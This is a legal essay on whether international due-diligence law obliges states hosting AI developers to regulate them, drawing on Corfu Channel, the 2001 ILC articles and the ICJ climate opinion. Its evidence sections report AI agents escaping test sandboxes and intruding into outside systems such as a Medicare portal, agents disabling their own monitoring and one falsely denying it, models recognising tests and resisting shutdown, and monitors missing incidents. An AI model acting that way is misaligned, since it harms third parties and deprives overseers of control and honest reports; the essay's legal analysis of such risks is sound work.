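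Many AI harms are hard to fit into this scheme. If an AI controller opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant, the poison in the river is clearly a physical consequence. But when a model gives a criminal instructions for making the poison, the harm depends on the criminal's decision. A lawyer could answer that "policy decision" suggests a choice by a government, not a criminal. That reading is possible, but the commentary also requires a natural process to connect the activity with the damage, and giving advice is not obviously such a process.

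The Commission added the physical requirement to keep its subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. It did not conclude that states may ignore all other dangers, so the articles are weak evidence against a wider duty. They also offer little support for one.

The articles also have limited authority. Pemmaraju (2023), the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly merely "took note" of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no UN treaty based on them. But in 2025 the ICJ cited the commentary to the articles on how much care to expect from wealthier states (291), so a government could not dismiss the articles as purely academic.

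### Low probabilities of disaster

Article 2 of the 2001 articles also addresses how to treat a disaster that will probably never happen, a question both climate opinions left open. It defines the risk of significant harm to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

Three hypothetical factories stand near a border. The first has an even chance each year of a leak that would kill most of the fish in a neighbouring country's river. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20,000 people there. The third has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of the same leak as the first, but cannot explode. The articles cover the first two factories but not the third, because the commentary excludes a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. A test based only on probability would treat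 the second and third factories alike, although the second causes two expected deaths a year.

This matters for rare catastrophes because a government could not defend itself merely by showing that the disaster was improbable. The commentary similarly describes ultra-hazardous activities as those whose danger seldom materialises but may be grave when it does. The ICJ refers to assessing the risk and level of harm "combined", which closely resembles the Commission's "combined effect" and makes it easier to read the climate opinion the same way.

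The article gives no lower limit for a "low" probability and does not define "disastrous". More importantly, a low probability differs from an unknown one. Engineers can estimate how likely a pressure vessel is to fail from the records of thousands of others, but there is no comparable record for AI systems that exceed human abilities.

According to the commentary, risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer would have appreciated, even if the people running the activity were unaware of it. States also have a continuing obligation to identify activities that involve such a risk. The Commission declined to attach a list of dangerous activities, partly because "fast evolving technology" would soon make it out of date. A government therefore could not object that the text does not mention AI, but a claimant would still have to show that an informed observer would recognise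 the danger.

### The dispute over cyberspace

States have already debated whether to extend due diligence to information technology. In 2013, a UN group of governmental experts agreed that international law applies to states' use of this technology. According to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter published by the UN's disarmament research institute, the experts recognised obligations under the law of state responsibility but only "certain expectations regarding due diligence". Binding law and voluntary norms were separate topics in later UN talks.

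A further group of experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. One is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. This is almost the same as the Corfu Channel rule, except that the norm is not binding.

The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that because states had called this a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough practice to establish a customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. In 2020, Israel had taken a similar view, and New Zealand had said it was not yet convinced that a specific obligation for cyberspace had emerged. The United Kingdom's argument is not conclusive, since another of the eleven norms concerns respect for human rights, which no government would call optional.

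The Netherlands took the opposite position in 2019. It regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right, though it acknowledged that not all countries agree. A later EU declaration also includes due diligence in a common understanding of how international law applies to cyberspace. According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, every member state and several others support the declaration. South Korea's position is less clear because, according to EU Cyber Direct, it strongly emphasizes due diligence but prefers voluntary norms to a new binding instrument.

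Even states that accept the Corfu Channel rule may disagree about which cyber operations violate another state's rights. In July 2025, Thailand affirmed that sovereignty applies in full to state activities in cyberspace. In an updated position published at about the same time, New Zealand accepts that some unauthorised intrusions do not violate territorial sovereignty. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand also considers necessary defensive measures against malicious actors lawful if the measures are minimally destructive. This view is difficult to reconcile with the finding against Britain's minesweeping in Corfu Channel.

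States divide differently over due diligence than over the better-known question of a new treaty. In the UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025, states including Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan proposed new binding rules, while the EU and states including Japan, Australia and Israel emphasised existing law. Israel and the Netherlands were therefore on the same side about the treaty, but they disagreed about whether existing law contains a duty of due diligence for cyberspace.

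Global Partners Digital (2025) called international law arguably the most divisive issue in those talks. The final report confirmed that international law applies, but left a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to consider how it applies (Digital Watch, *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*). The forum's organisational session was due on 30 and 31 March 2026 (interface, *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*).

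Much of this dispute is about whether a general rule covers a new field by default. On the Dutch view, it does unless states have made an exception. On the British view, somebody must first show that states accept the rule in that field. The climate opinion gives the Dutch view some support. When participants argued that the duty of prevention applied only to direct cross-border harm, the ICJ relied on its earlier statements of the general duty and did not look for separate practice on the climate (133 and 134). But it was extending an environmental duty to another part of the environment. The same step would be harder to justify in cyberspace, where several governments have expressly doubted that the duty applies.

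### Which AI harms fit the duty

Existing law already covers *damage to ecosystems*. If an AI system that runs a dam, a refinery or a fishing fleet harms the environment of another state or the high seas, the customary duty applies as it would if a human ran it. Precaution applies too, because the ICJ made it part of that duty.

An engineered pathogen spreads by natural processes and injures people, so a laboratory that might release one by accident clearly falls within the 2001 articles. If the pathogen could also infect livestock or wild animals, the environmental duty would cover it as well. The developer of a model that helped to design the pathogen is further removed from the harm. The physical link would be clear if the developer also operated an automated laboratory, but if it only sold access to a chatbot, a claimant would have to argue that the user's decision did not break that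 link.

The 1949 Corfu Channel rule fits a cross-border cyberattack better than the 2001 articles do. A government that knows criminals on its territory are using AI agents to disable a foreign hospital would face a strong claim under that rule, however the debate about cyber-specific duties is resolved. The claim would be weaker if the government had only a general warning that such agents might be misused. The 2001 articles require harm through physical consequences, which would rarely include stolen data but would probably include an attack that opened a dam's floodgates.

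The harmed state might also have to bring its complaint alone. The ICJ found that any state may invoke a breach because states have a common interest in global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas (440), and a hospital network is not part of those commons.

*Loss of control over an AI system* is the hardest case. In one respect it fits the 2001 articles better than criminal misuse does, because no human decision comes between the system and the damage. If the system killed people in several countries, the harm would be serious enough for Article 2 to cover even a low probability of it. But a claimant would have to establish that probability. The system might also act first through networks, markets or persuasion, whereas the commentary was written with explosions and leaking reservoirs in mind.

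Corfu Channel is most useful once something has gone wrong. A government that learned that a system had copied itself to servers abroad and was resisting shutdown would know of a present danger to other states. Failing to warn them would closely resemble Albania's silence about the mines, and "elementary considerations of humanity" apply whether the danger is a mine or a computer program. This supports a duty to notify other states, which is a much weaker duty than one to stop the system's development.

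*Harm within one country* falls outside all of these rules. The commentary to the 2001 articles excludes activities that injure only the state where they take place, and Corfu Channel protects the rights of other states. If a government's AI system wrongly cuts off citizens' benefits, or a domestic company's fabricated videos cause a riot in the capital, the people affected must rely on national law and human rights law.

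## Whether the evidence on AI risk meets the courts' tests

A case against a government for failing to regulate AI developers would need evidence of risk, whether the claimant relied on the customary duty of prevention or on the right to life. The ICJ linked what a state must do to the strength of the evidence, but it was writing about environmental harm. Applying its three levels to AI assumes that due diligence works the same way for other dangers, which some governments would dispute. If it does, a court would probably begin as the ICJ did, by looking for the best available science.

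### Two international assessments

The older of the two main assessments grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews research published before December 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads a team of more than 30 writers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on a draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The nominating governments include China but not the United States. The report focuses on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems and recommends no policies.

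The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on 26 August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's 40 members serve until February 2029 and report every year. Their first publication was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. The report represents their "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The United Nations (2026) announced in a press release that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

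Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve faster than researchers can study their effects, so a government that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues add that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures. Both bodies found that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, that its contribution to biological weapons is hard to measure, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The last finding weakens other evidence, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

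### Comparison with the IPCC

The ICJ relied primarily on the IPCC's reports, "which participants agree constitute the best available science" on climate change (paragraph 74 of the text circulated by the United Nations). A court considering AI could not expect the same agreement. The General Assembly approved the AI panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), but the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, voted against.

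| Point | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Approve each summary line by line and accept the full report | Nominate advisers who comment on a draft | Appointed the members through the General Assembly |
| Statement of confidence | Fixed scale, on which "very likely" means at least 90% | Ordinary language, with evidence gaps for each topic | Ordinary language, with a list of evidence gaps |
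| Record | Six completed assessment cycles | Two editions, in 2025 and 2026 | One preliminary report |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, but none has approved the AI reports, so any government could still dispute the AI findings in court. The AI reports also have no fixed scale for likelihood. When the AI panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a judge cannot tell whether it means a chance of 1% or 40%.

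Still, "best available" is a comparative standard, so a court would need only a reason to prefer these reports to whatever the parties offered instead, not an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The reports meet some of the Inter-American Court's criteria for good science, since outside experts reviewed the Safety Report and both reports state what remains uncertain. They do less well on reproducibility, because much of the evidence comes from developers' tests of their own models. The United Nations panel observes that government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

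Some of the same people worked on both reports, so agreement between them counts for less than agreement between two separate teams would. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly.

A court that accepted both reports as the best available science would also have to consider their conclusion that the evidence on some of the gravest risks is limited.

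### Surveys of expert opinion

Advocates of regulation often cite what AI researchers believe. The largest survey of these researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures.

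*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of survey respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, although a majority was optimistic. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the lower figure soon after asserting "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. "Consensus" seems too strong, because the survey shows widespread concern but deep disagreement about the size of the risk, though someone who puts the chance at 5% may well consider that significant.

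Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) covered a shorter period and a wider range of harm in a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may then revise their own. Each expert rated whichever of 24 risks fell within their expertise, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

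The experts estimated, on average, that if governments and organisations added no new safeguards, the chance of catastrophe would be 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5). With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%. The estimate for misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%.

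Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe is also so broad that the average may combine one expert's estimate for an expensive software failure with another's for a pandemic. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

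Estimates by individual experts are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of up to 99.9% and notes that many experts give no time frame, mean different things by "doom", and rely on assumptions that greatly affect the result. It still considers such estimates important for setting priorities and making policy. The results also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question, the average answer before the event was 50.5%.

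Surveys are more useful to a court for ruling out the highest level of evidence than for establishing the lower ones. The ICJ's most demanding standard requires generally recognised evidence that significant harm is "highly probable" (283), and a median of 5% and an average of 21% are both far below that. At the lower levels, the surveys show that many qualified people take the danger seriously, but a judge would also want to know their reasons.

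### Intrusions and other incidents in 2026

Until 2026, most evidence of AI agents overstepping their instructions came from laboratory experiments. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. One of the models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test it was taking (Willison, 2026).

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

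Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the four incidents in September. In each, testers had asked a model to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards built into released versions. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

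In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time, though the company was unsure how well such results predict behavior outside a simulation.

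These incidents are good evidence that an AI agent can harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, and that testing before release can miss this tendency. They are much weaker evidence that an AI system would turn against its developers. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the task. One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate separately.

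The cybersecurity specialist McKerchar, writing for Sophos, regards the disclosures as "more of a containment story than an attacker story", in which familiar security measures still decide the outcome. That is largely right for Anthropic's four cases, which proper isolation from the internet would have prevented. This view is less reassuring about OpenAI's model, which escaped from an environment meant to be isolated. It also does not explain a separate case mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

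Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models broke into real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These intrusions are hard to blame on one company's methods, but an intrusion during a test is far from a catastrophe.

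By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, including a breach of an Australian Medicare portal, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, the company described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Neither of these two cases caused severe harm, but they matter more than their immediate effects suggest because developers rely on monitoring to notice when a system is out of control.

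### Cyberattack

The evidence on cyberattacks reaches the ICJ's second level, reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm. Bengio and colleagues include cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence, and report that criminal and state-associated groups actively use general-purpose AI. In a 2025 espionage campaign, attackers used an Anthropic model against 30 organisations. CircleID, an internet news site, reports that about 80% to 90% of the execution ran without direct human control, though only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

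Capabilities have since improved quickly. The United Nations panel reports that in about a year, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% on a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known software flaws. Models also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including some that decades of human review had missed.

A claimant could argue for the third level because "significant" harm need only be more than detectable, and with criminals already using these tools, some harm of that size seems almost certain. But the same tools help defenders find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will benefit more. While that is unsettled, a court could not easily find general scientific recognition that AI makes significant additional harm highly probable, but the second level already requires appropriate measures.

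### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological misuse falls near the top of the first level, plausible indications of a potential risk. General-purpose models can provide information about pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

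Failing to rule out a risk does not establish that it exists. A novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much these barriers still hold novices back. The UN panel reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents. But it considers the extent of the risk "poorly understood" and says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions on the subject.

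A claimant might reply that paragraph 293 requires reliable evidence of a risk, not of an attack, and that lowering the expertise needed for an attack itself increases the risk. This argument is serious, and a careful trial showing that novices complete the difficult laboratory steps more often with AI would probably settle it. Without such a result, a court could not easily call the evidence reliable when the scientific body it relied on had declined to reach a conclusion. The severity of the possible harm might still raise the standard of care, as the ICJ's combined test suggests and as happens under the 2001 articles for low-probability disasters.

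### Loss of control

"Loss of control" covers two different dangers. One is that an agent exceeds its instructions and damages someone else's systems. That risk belongs at the second level, because incidents at several companies, one of which has published detailed experiments, are reliable evidence of it.

The other danger, which worries Druzin and colleagues, is that people might permanently lose control of a system capable of killing on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They found that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Their evidence ends in 2025, before any of the incidents disclosed in 2026. By July 2026, the UN panel was warning that the risk grows significantly as systems act more independently, and that developers lack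 reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous ones.

There is now evidence for several of the steps that would lead to a lasting loss of control. In the laboratory, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They can recognise tests, and in 2026 they entered outside systems and weakened monitoring. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing involved was real. But no system is known to have withstood a determined effort to shut it down, and nobody can say how likely the remaining steps are. Lasting loss of control therefore falls at the first level.

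### Whether this is only speculation

A sceptic would place lasting loss of control below all three levels. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Researchers often design such studies to provoke bad behaviour, so the results may reflect the design more than ordinary use. If a scenario counts as a plausible indication of risk because some specialists find it credible, almost any new technology with persuasive critics would meet the threshold. The Seabed Disputes Chamber coined the phrase "plausible indications" in 2011 when it was considering machines whose physical effects on the seabed were easy to describe.

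The objection that AI risk is speculative was stronger a few years ago. Suppose an engineer writes an essay arguing that a new kind of lift controller might one day ignore the stop button. Without other evidence, a safety inspector could fairly call this speculation. Then, in three trials, the controller treats the stop signal as a fault and carries the lift past its floor. Nobody is hurt, and cutting the power still works. The inspector would be careless to ignore these trials, even though they do not prove that the lift will ever become unstoppable.

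The Chamber's words support a similar distinction. An "indication" suggests an observable sign, not only an argument, while "plausible" suggests a mechanism that competent people find credible. The incidents of 2026 are observable signs of part of the mechanism researchers had described. On this reading, a government could have dismissed the warning more easily in 2015 than it can now. This matters because a state can breach the duty only once there are plausible indications to disregard.

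Sceptics might add that AI companies profit from making their products seem powerful. That is a reason to be cautious about a company's forecasts, but a weaker reason to doubt reports that the company's own tests failed and that its models broke into other people's systems.

The sceptics are partly right. The evidence for abilities that no system has yet shown, such as surviving indefinitely against coordinated human opposition, is still inference from weaker systems. A government may reasonably give such scenarios less weight than conduct already observed. But that does not justify ignoring them, and the ICJ's lowest level requires little more than serious attention.

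### The duty to find out

The ICJ requires states to "actively pursue" scientific information about a risk (283) but did not specify how much evidence must exist before this duty begins. A government might argue that the whole duty of prevention arises only where there is a risk of significant harm (274), so mere indications of such a risk do not oblige it to do research.

That argument is circular, because a state would have to investigate only after an investigation had established the risk. The duty to seek information is better read as applying at the lowest level, that of a plausible warning, because an official who receives one cannot decide how to respond without trying to learn whether it is correct. A state need not investigate every conjecture that falls below that level.

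The duty may matter more for AI than it did for the climate, because much of the evidence about frontier models is in the developers' own records, whereas scientists could measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. The public knows of Anthropic's four incidents because the company chose to search its files and publish the results. A government that waited for independent science before acting could therefore depend on evidence that only the developers can supply.

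The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. That might excuse them, but it would hardly excuse a wealthy state that hosts the developers. Such a state would also struggle to claim that nobody had warned it. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He was describing a political responsibility. The report does not by itself prove any particular danger, but it shows governments where evidence is missing.

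## What the duty would require of a state that hosts AI developers

Several governments would dispute that the duty to prevent significant harm covers AI. If it does, a state that hosts developers still has to work out what the duty requires. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) sets out the steps, from risk, knowledge and capability to measures, assessment and notification. Two cases show where these steps would lead for AI: an intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026 and a hypothetical training run.

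### The Medicare portal breach

The most detailed account is a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public files.

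OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable". He said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised within a week (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026) and later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

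The host state here is the United States, where OpenAI is based. The actual damage was small, but the duty concerns the risk of harm, and an agent that can run commands on a foreign government's server could delete or corrupt what it finds there. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, similarly treats the incident's immediate effects as less significant than what it revealed about Australia's preparedness.

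It is harder to establish what the US government should have known by 19 June. At the start of that month, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for reviewing the national security risks of advanced models before their public release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). The government therefore knew that such models could be dangerous. But OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing their agents' intrusions only in July. In June, the United States could still have argued that there were only plausible indications of this particular danger, an agent breaking into outside systems during ordinary research. That argument is much weaker now, because new knowledge can raise the standard of care (paragraph 284).

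The United States could hardly argue that it lacks the capability, because the Court expects more care from a state with a well-developed economy and institutions (291).

### What diligent regulation would have changed

The legislation the Court requires (281) might oblige a company to isolate or closely supervise any AI agent that lacks the usual safeguards, to detect unauthorised access quickly, and to report it. A regulator would also have to check whether the company's monitoring works. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

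Of these rules, the one on monitoring would have mattered most. OpenAI's email reached Australia 83 days after the intrusion. For up to 54 of those days, the company does not seem to have noticed what its agent had done, and at least 29 more passed after it had documented the incident. If a law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by 15 August, but only better monitoring could have brought the warning forward to June.

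No government could assess billions of agent runs one by one. The ICJ faced the same difficulty with emissions and accepted general procedures for whole classes of activity (298). A regulator could treat all agents with internet access and reduced safeguards as one class, and require a separate assessment for an unusually capable model.

The Court's notification rule applies to planned activities that create a risk of significant harm, where other states' views are needed to decide on preventive measures (299), so the United States would not have had to warn Australia before every research task. After an accident, Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm is more useful. It requires the state of origin to notify affected states of an emergency without delay. The duty falls on the government, which can pass on only what it knows, so it needs a law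 that requires companies to report to it.

To show that the United States had breached its duty, Australia would need more than the intrusion as evidence. It would have to argue that a diligent government would already have had binding rules on testing, monitoring and reporting. The argument is fairly strong for reporting, because a reporting rule imposes little burden and the company knew of the incident for weeks. It is weaker for the claim that regulation should have prevented the intrusion, because people outside the companies knew so little in June. If Australia won, the United States would mainly have to adopt the missing rules, since the damage would justify little compensation.

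### Current law in the United States, the European Union and China

The main rules differ widely in what they require of developers.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Main weakness as due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 2026 order asking companies to let the government assess models before release | Voluntary |
| California | SB 53: published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents | High threshold for reporting an incident |
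| New York | RAISE Act: published safety protocols and incident reports within 72 hours | Applies only from 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act: assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and reports of serious incidents | Exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market |
| China | 2023 measures: security assessment and registration of generative AI services that can influence public opinion | Covers services offered to the public, with an emphasis on content |

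US federal policy is the furthest from what the ICJ described. Under the June order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before its release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A company may refuse, and the process would not have covered OpenAI's agent, which was for internal use. Congress had not regulated AI by mid-November (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

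International law treats a federation as one state, so American diplomats could cite the laws of individual states as part of the country's diligence. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, matters most because many of the developers are in California. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send California summaries of their assessments of such risks from using their models internally. But a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, with a narrow exception for models that deceive their developers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California said the attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Medicare breach probably would not have met it either.

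Compliance with SB 53 is also in doubt. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), OpenAI originally opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack.

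The US federal government has meanwhile tried to restrict regulation by US states. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes the government's December 2025 order as a crackdown. A country may choose which level of government regulates an activity, but its conduct would be hard to defend as diligent if its central government removed the only binding rules without replacing them.

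The EU's AI Act is closer to the Court's description. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a threshold of computing power. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them or restrict a model's availability. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act has, since July 2025, listed loss of control among the risks to assess. This largely answers the objection Druzin and colleagues made in March 2025 that the Act did not address the risk of a system escaping human control.

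China's 2023 measures come close to a licence for public chatbots, since many services require the company to complete a security assessment and register before launch. The measures do not apply to research that a company keeps to itself. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also commits the state in general terms to monitoring and assessing AI risks.

Most of these rules begin to apply when a company releases a model, though California also has provisions on internal use. The breach in Australia happened while the agent was still internal. To meet the duty, a host state would have to regulate development and testing as well as release.

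### A training run with a 1 per cent chance of disaster

Suppose a company in a wealthy state plans a large training run. The government's testing institute calculates a 1% chance that the resulting system will kill 100,000 people, all of them abroad. Everyone accepts this figure for now.

This probability is small but well measured, like the one in 200 chance that a dam will fail. The state must therefore take appropriate measures (293), and the severity of the harm calls for considerable care. Precaution adds little here because the probability is not in doubt.

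The next step is to choose the measures. The figures below are invented, and each cost is in addition to the cost of the measure above it.

| Measure | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected deaths abroad | Added cost | Cost per expected death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,000 | None | – |
| Independent testing during the run | 0.4% | 400 | $100 million | About $170,000 |
| Halt until the company proves it can contain the system | 0.1% | 100 | $2 billion | About $6.7 million |
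| Permanent ban | 0% | 0 | $20 billion | $200 million |

On these figures, a government that declined to spend so little on testing to avoid 600 expected deaths could not plausibly claim to have been diligent. It is also hard to argue that the law requires a ban, because the last step to a ban is so expensive for what it adds.

The halt is a closer question. American regulators commonly value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million when they set safety rules, and by that standard the halt is worth its cost, but international law prescribes no such figure. The government could not fairly use a lower value just because the victims would be foreigners, since the duty is meant to protect people abroad. But the government could point to benefits that the table leaves out, such as medical treatments the system might help to develop.

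The calculation also treats a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths as equivalent to 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would pay more to avoid the first, because a disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and destabilise governments. The ICJ did not decide how much extra weight, if any, a state must give to such an outcome.

A 1% estimate would probably be an average of conflicting expert opinions, and whether the halt looks worth its cost depends on which expert's estimate is used. If the true probability were 0.1%, and each measure reduced it by the same proportion as before, the halt would cost about $67 million per expected death avoided. If the probability were 10%, the figure would be about $670,000.

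Precaution matters here, and so does the Rio Declaration's limit to "cost-effective measures". The government may not postpone testing merely because the experts disagree, since even at the 0.1% estimate testing costs about $1.7 million per expected death avoided, which is good value. Precaution does not determine which estimate the government should use for the halt. The Court noted that the cost of technologies may be "a crucial factor" in what can reasonably be expected of a state, depending on its capabilities (286), so a rich state would find it harder than a poor one to reject a measure as too expensive.

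The run is significant enough to require its own assessment, which must be done before the run starts if it is to influence the decision. The government would also have to notify and consult the states at risk. This could follow the 2001 articles, under which the state of origin waits up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity and may withhold industrial secrets or information vital to national security. Other states can object but cannot veto the activity.

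A state is judged by its conduct, so the government would breach its duty if it approved the run without an assessment, even if nothing went wrong. An uncomfortable consequence is that a government that assessed the risk, consulted other states, imposed the testing and then reasonably allowed the run to continue might have committed no breach even if the system killed 100,000 people.

### From disclosure to prohibition

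*Disclosure* is the mildest restraint. A company must publish its risk assessments and report incidents to a regulator, but it can continue its work. Plausible indications of a risk are enough to justify requiring disclosure, because the state needs the information to find out whether the danger is real.

*Testing* goes further because outsiders examine the model and may find something the company missed or chose not to disclose. A law on testing has to specify what happens after a bad result, or the company could note the result and proceed.

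Under a *licensing* system, a company needs permission before it begins work, and the government can attach conditions such as secure hardware or a limit on internet access. The 2001 articles support this approach, because Article 6 requires prior authorisation for every activity they cover. The developer must wait while officials decide, whereas under a disclosure rule it can keep working while they investigate.

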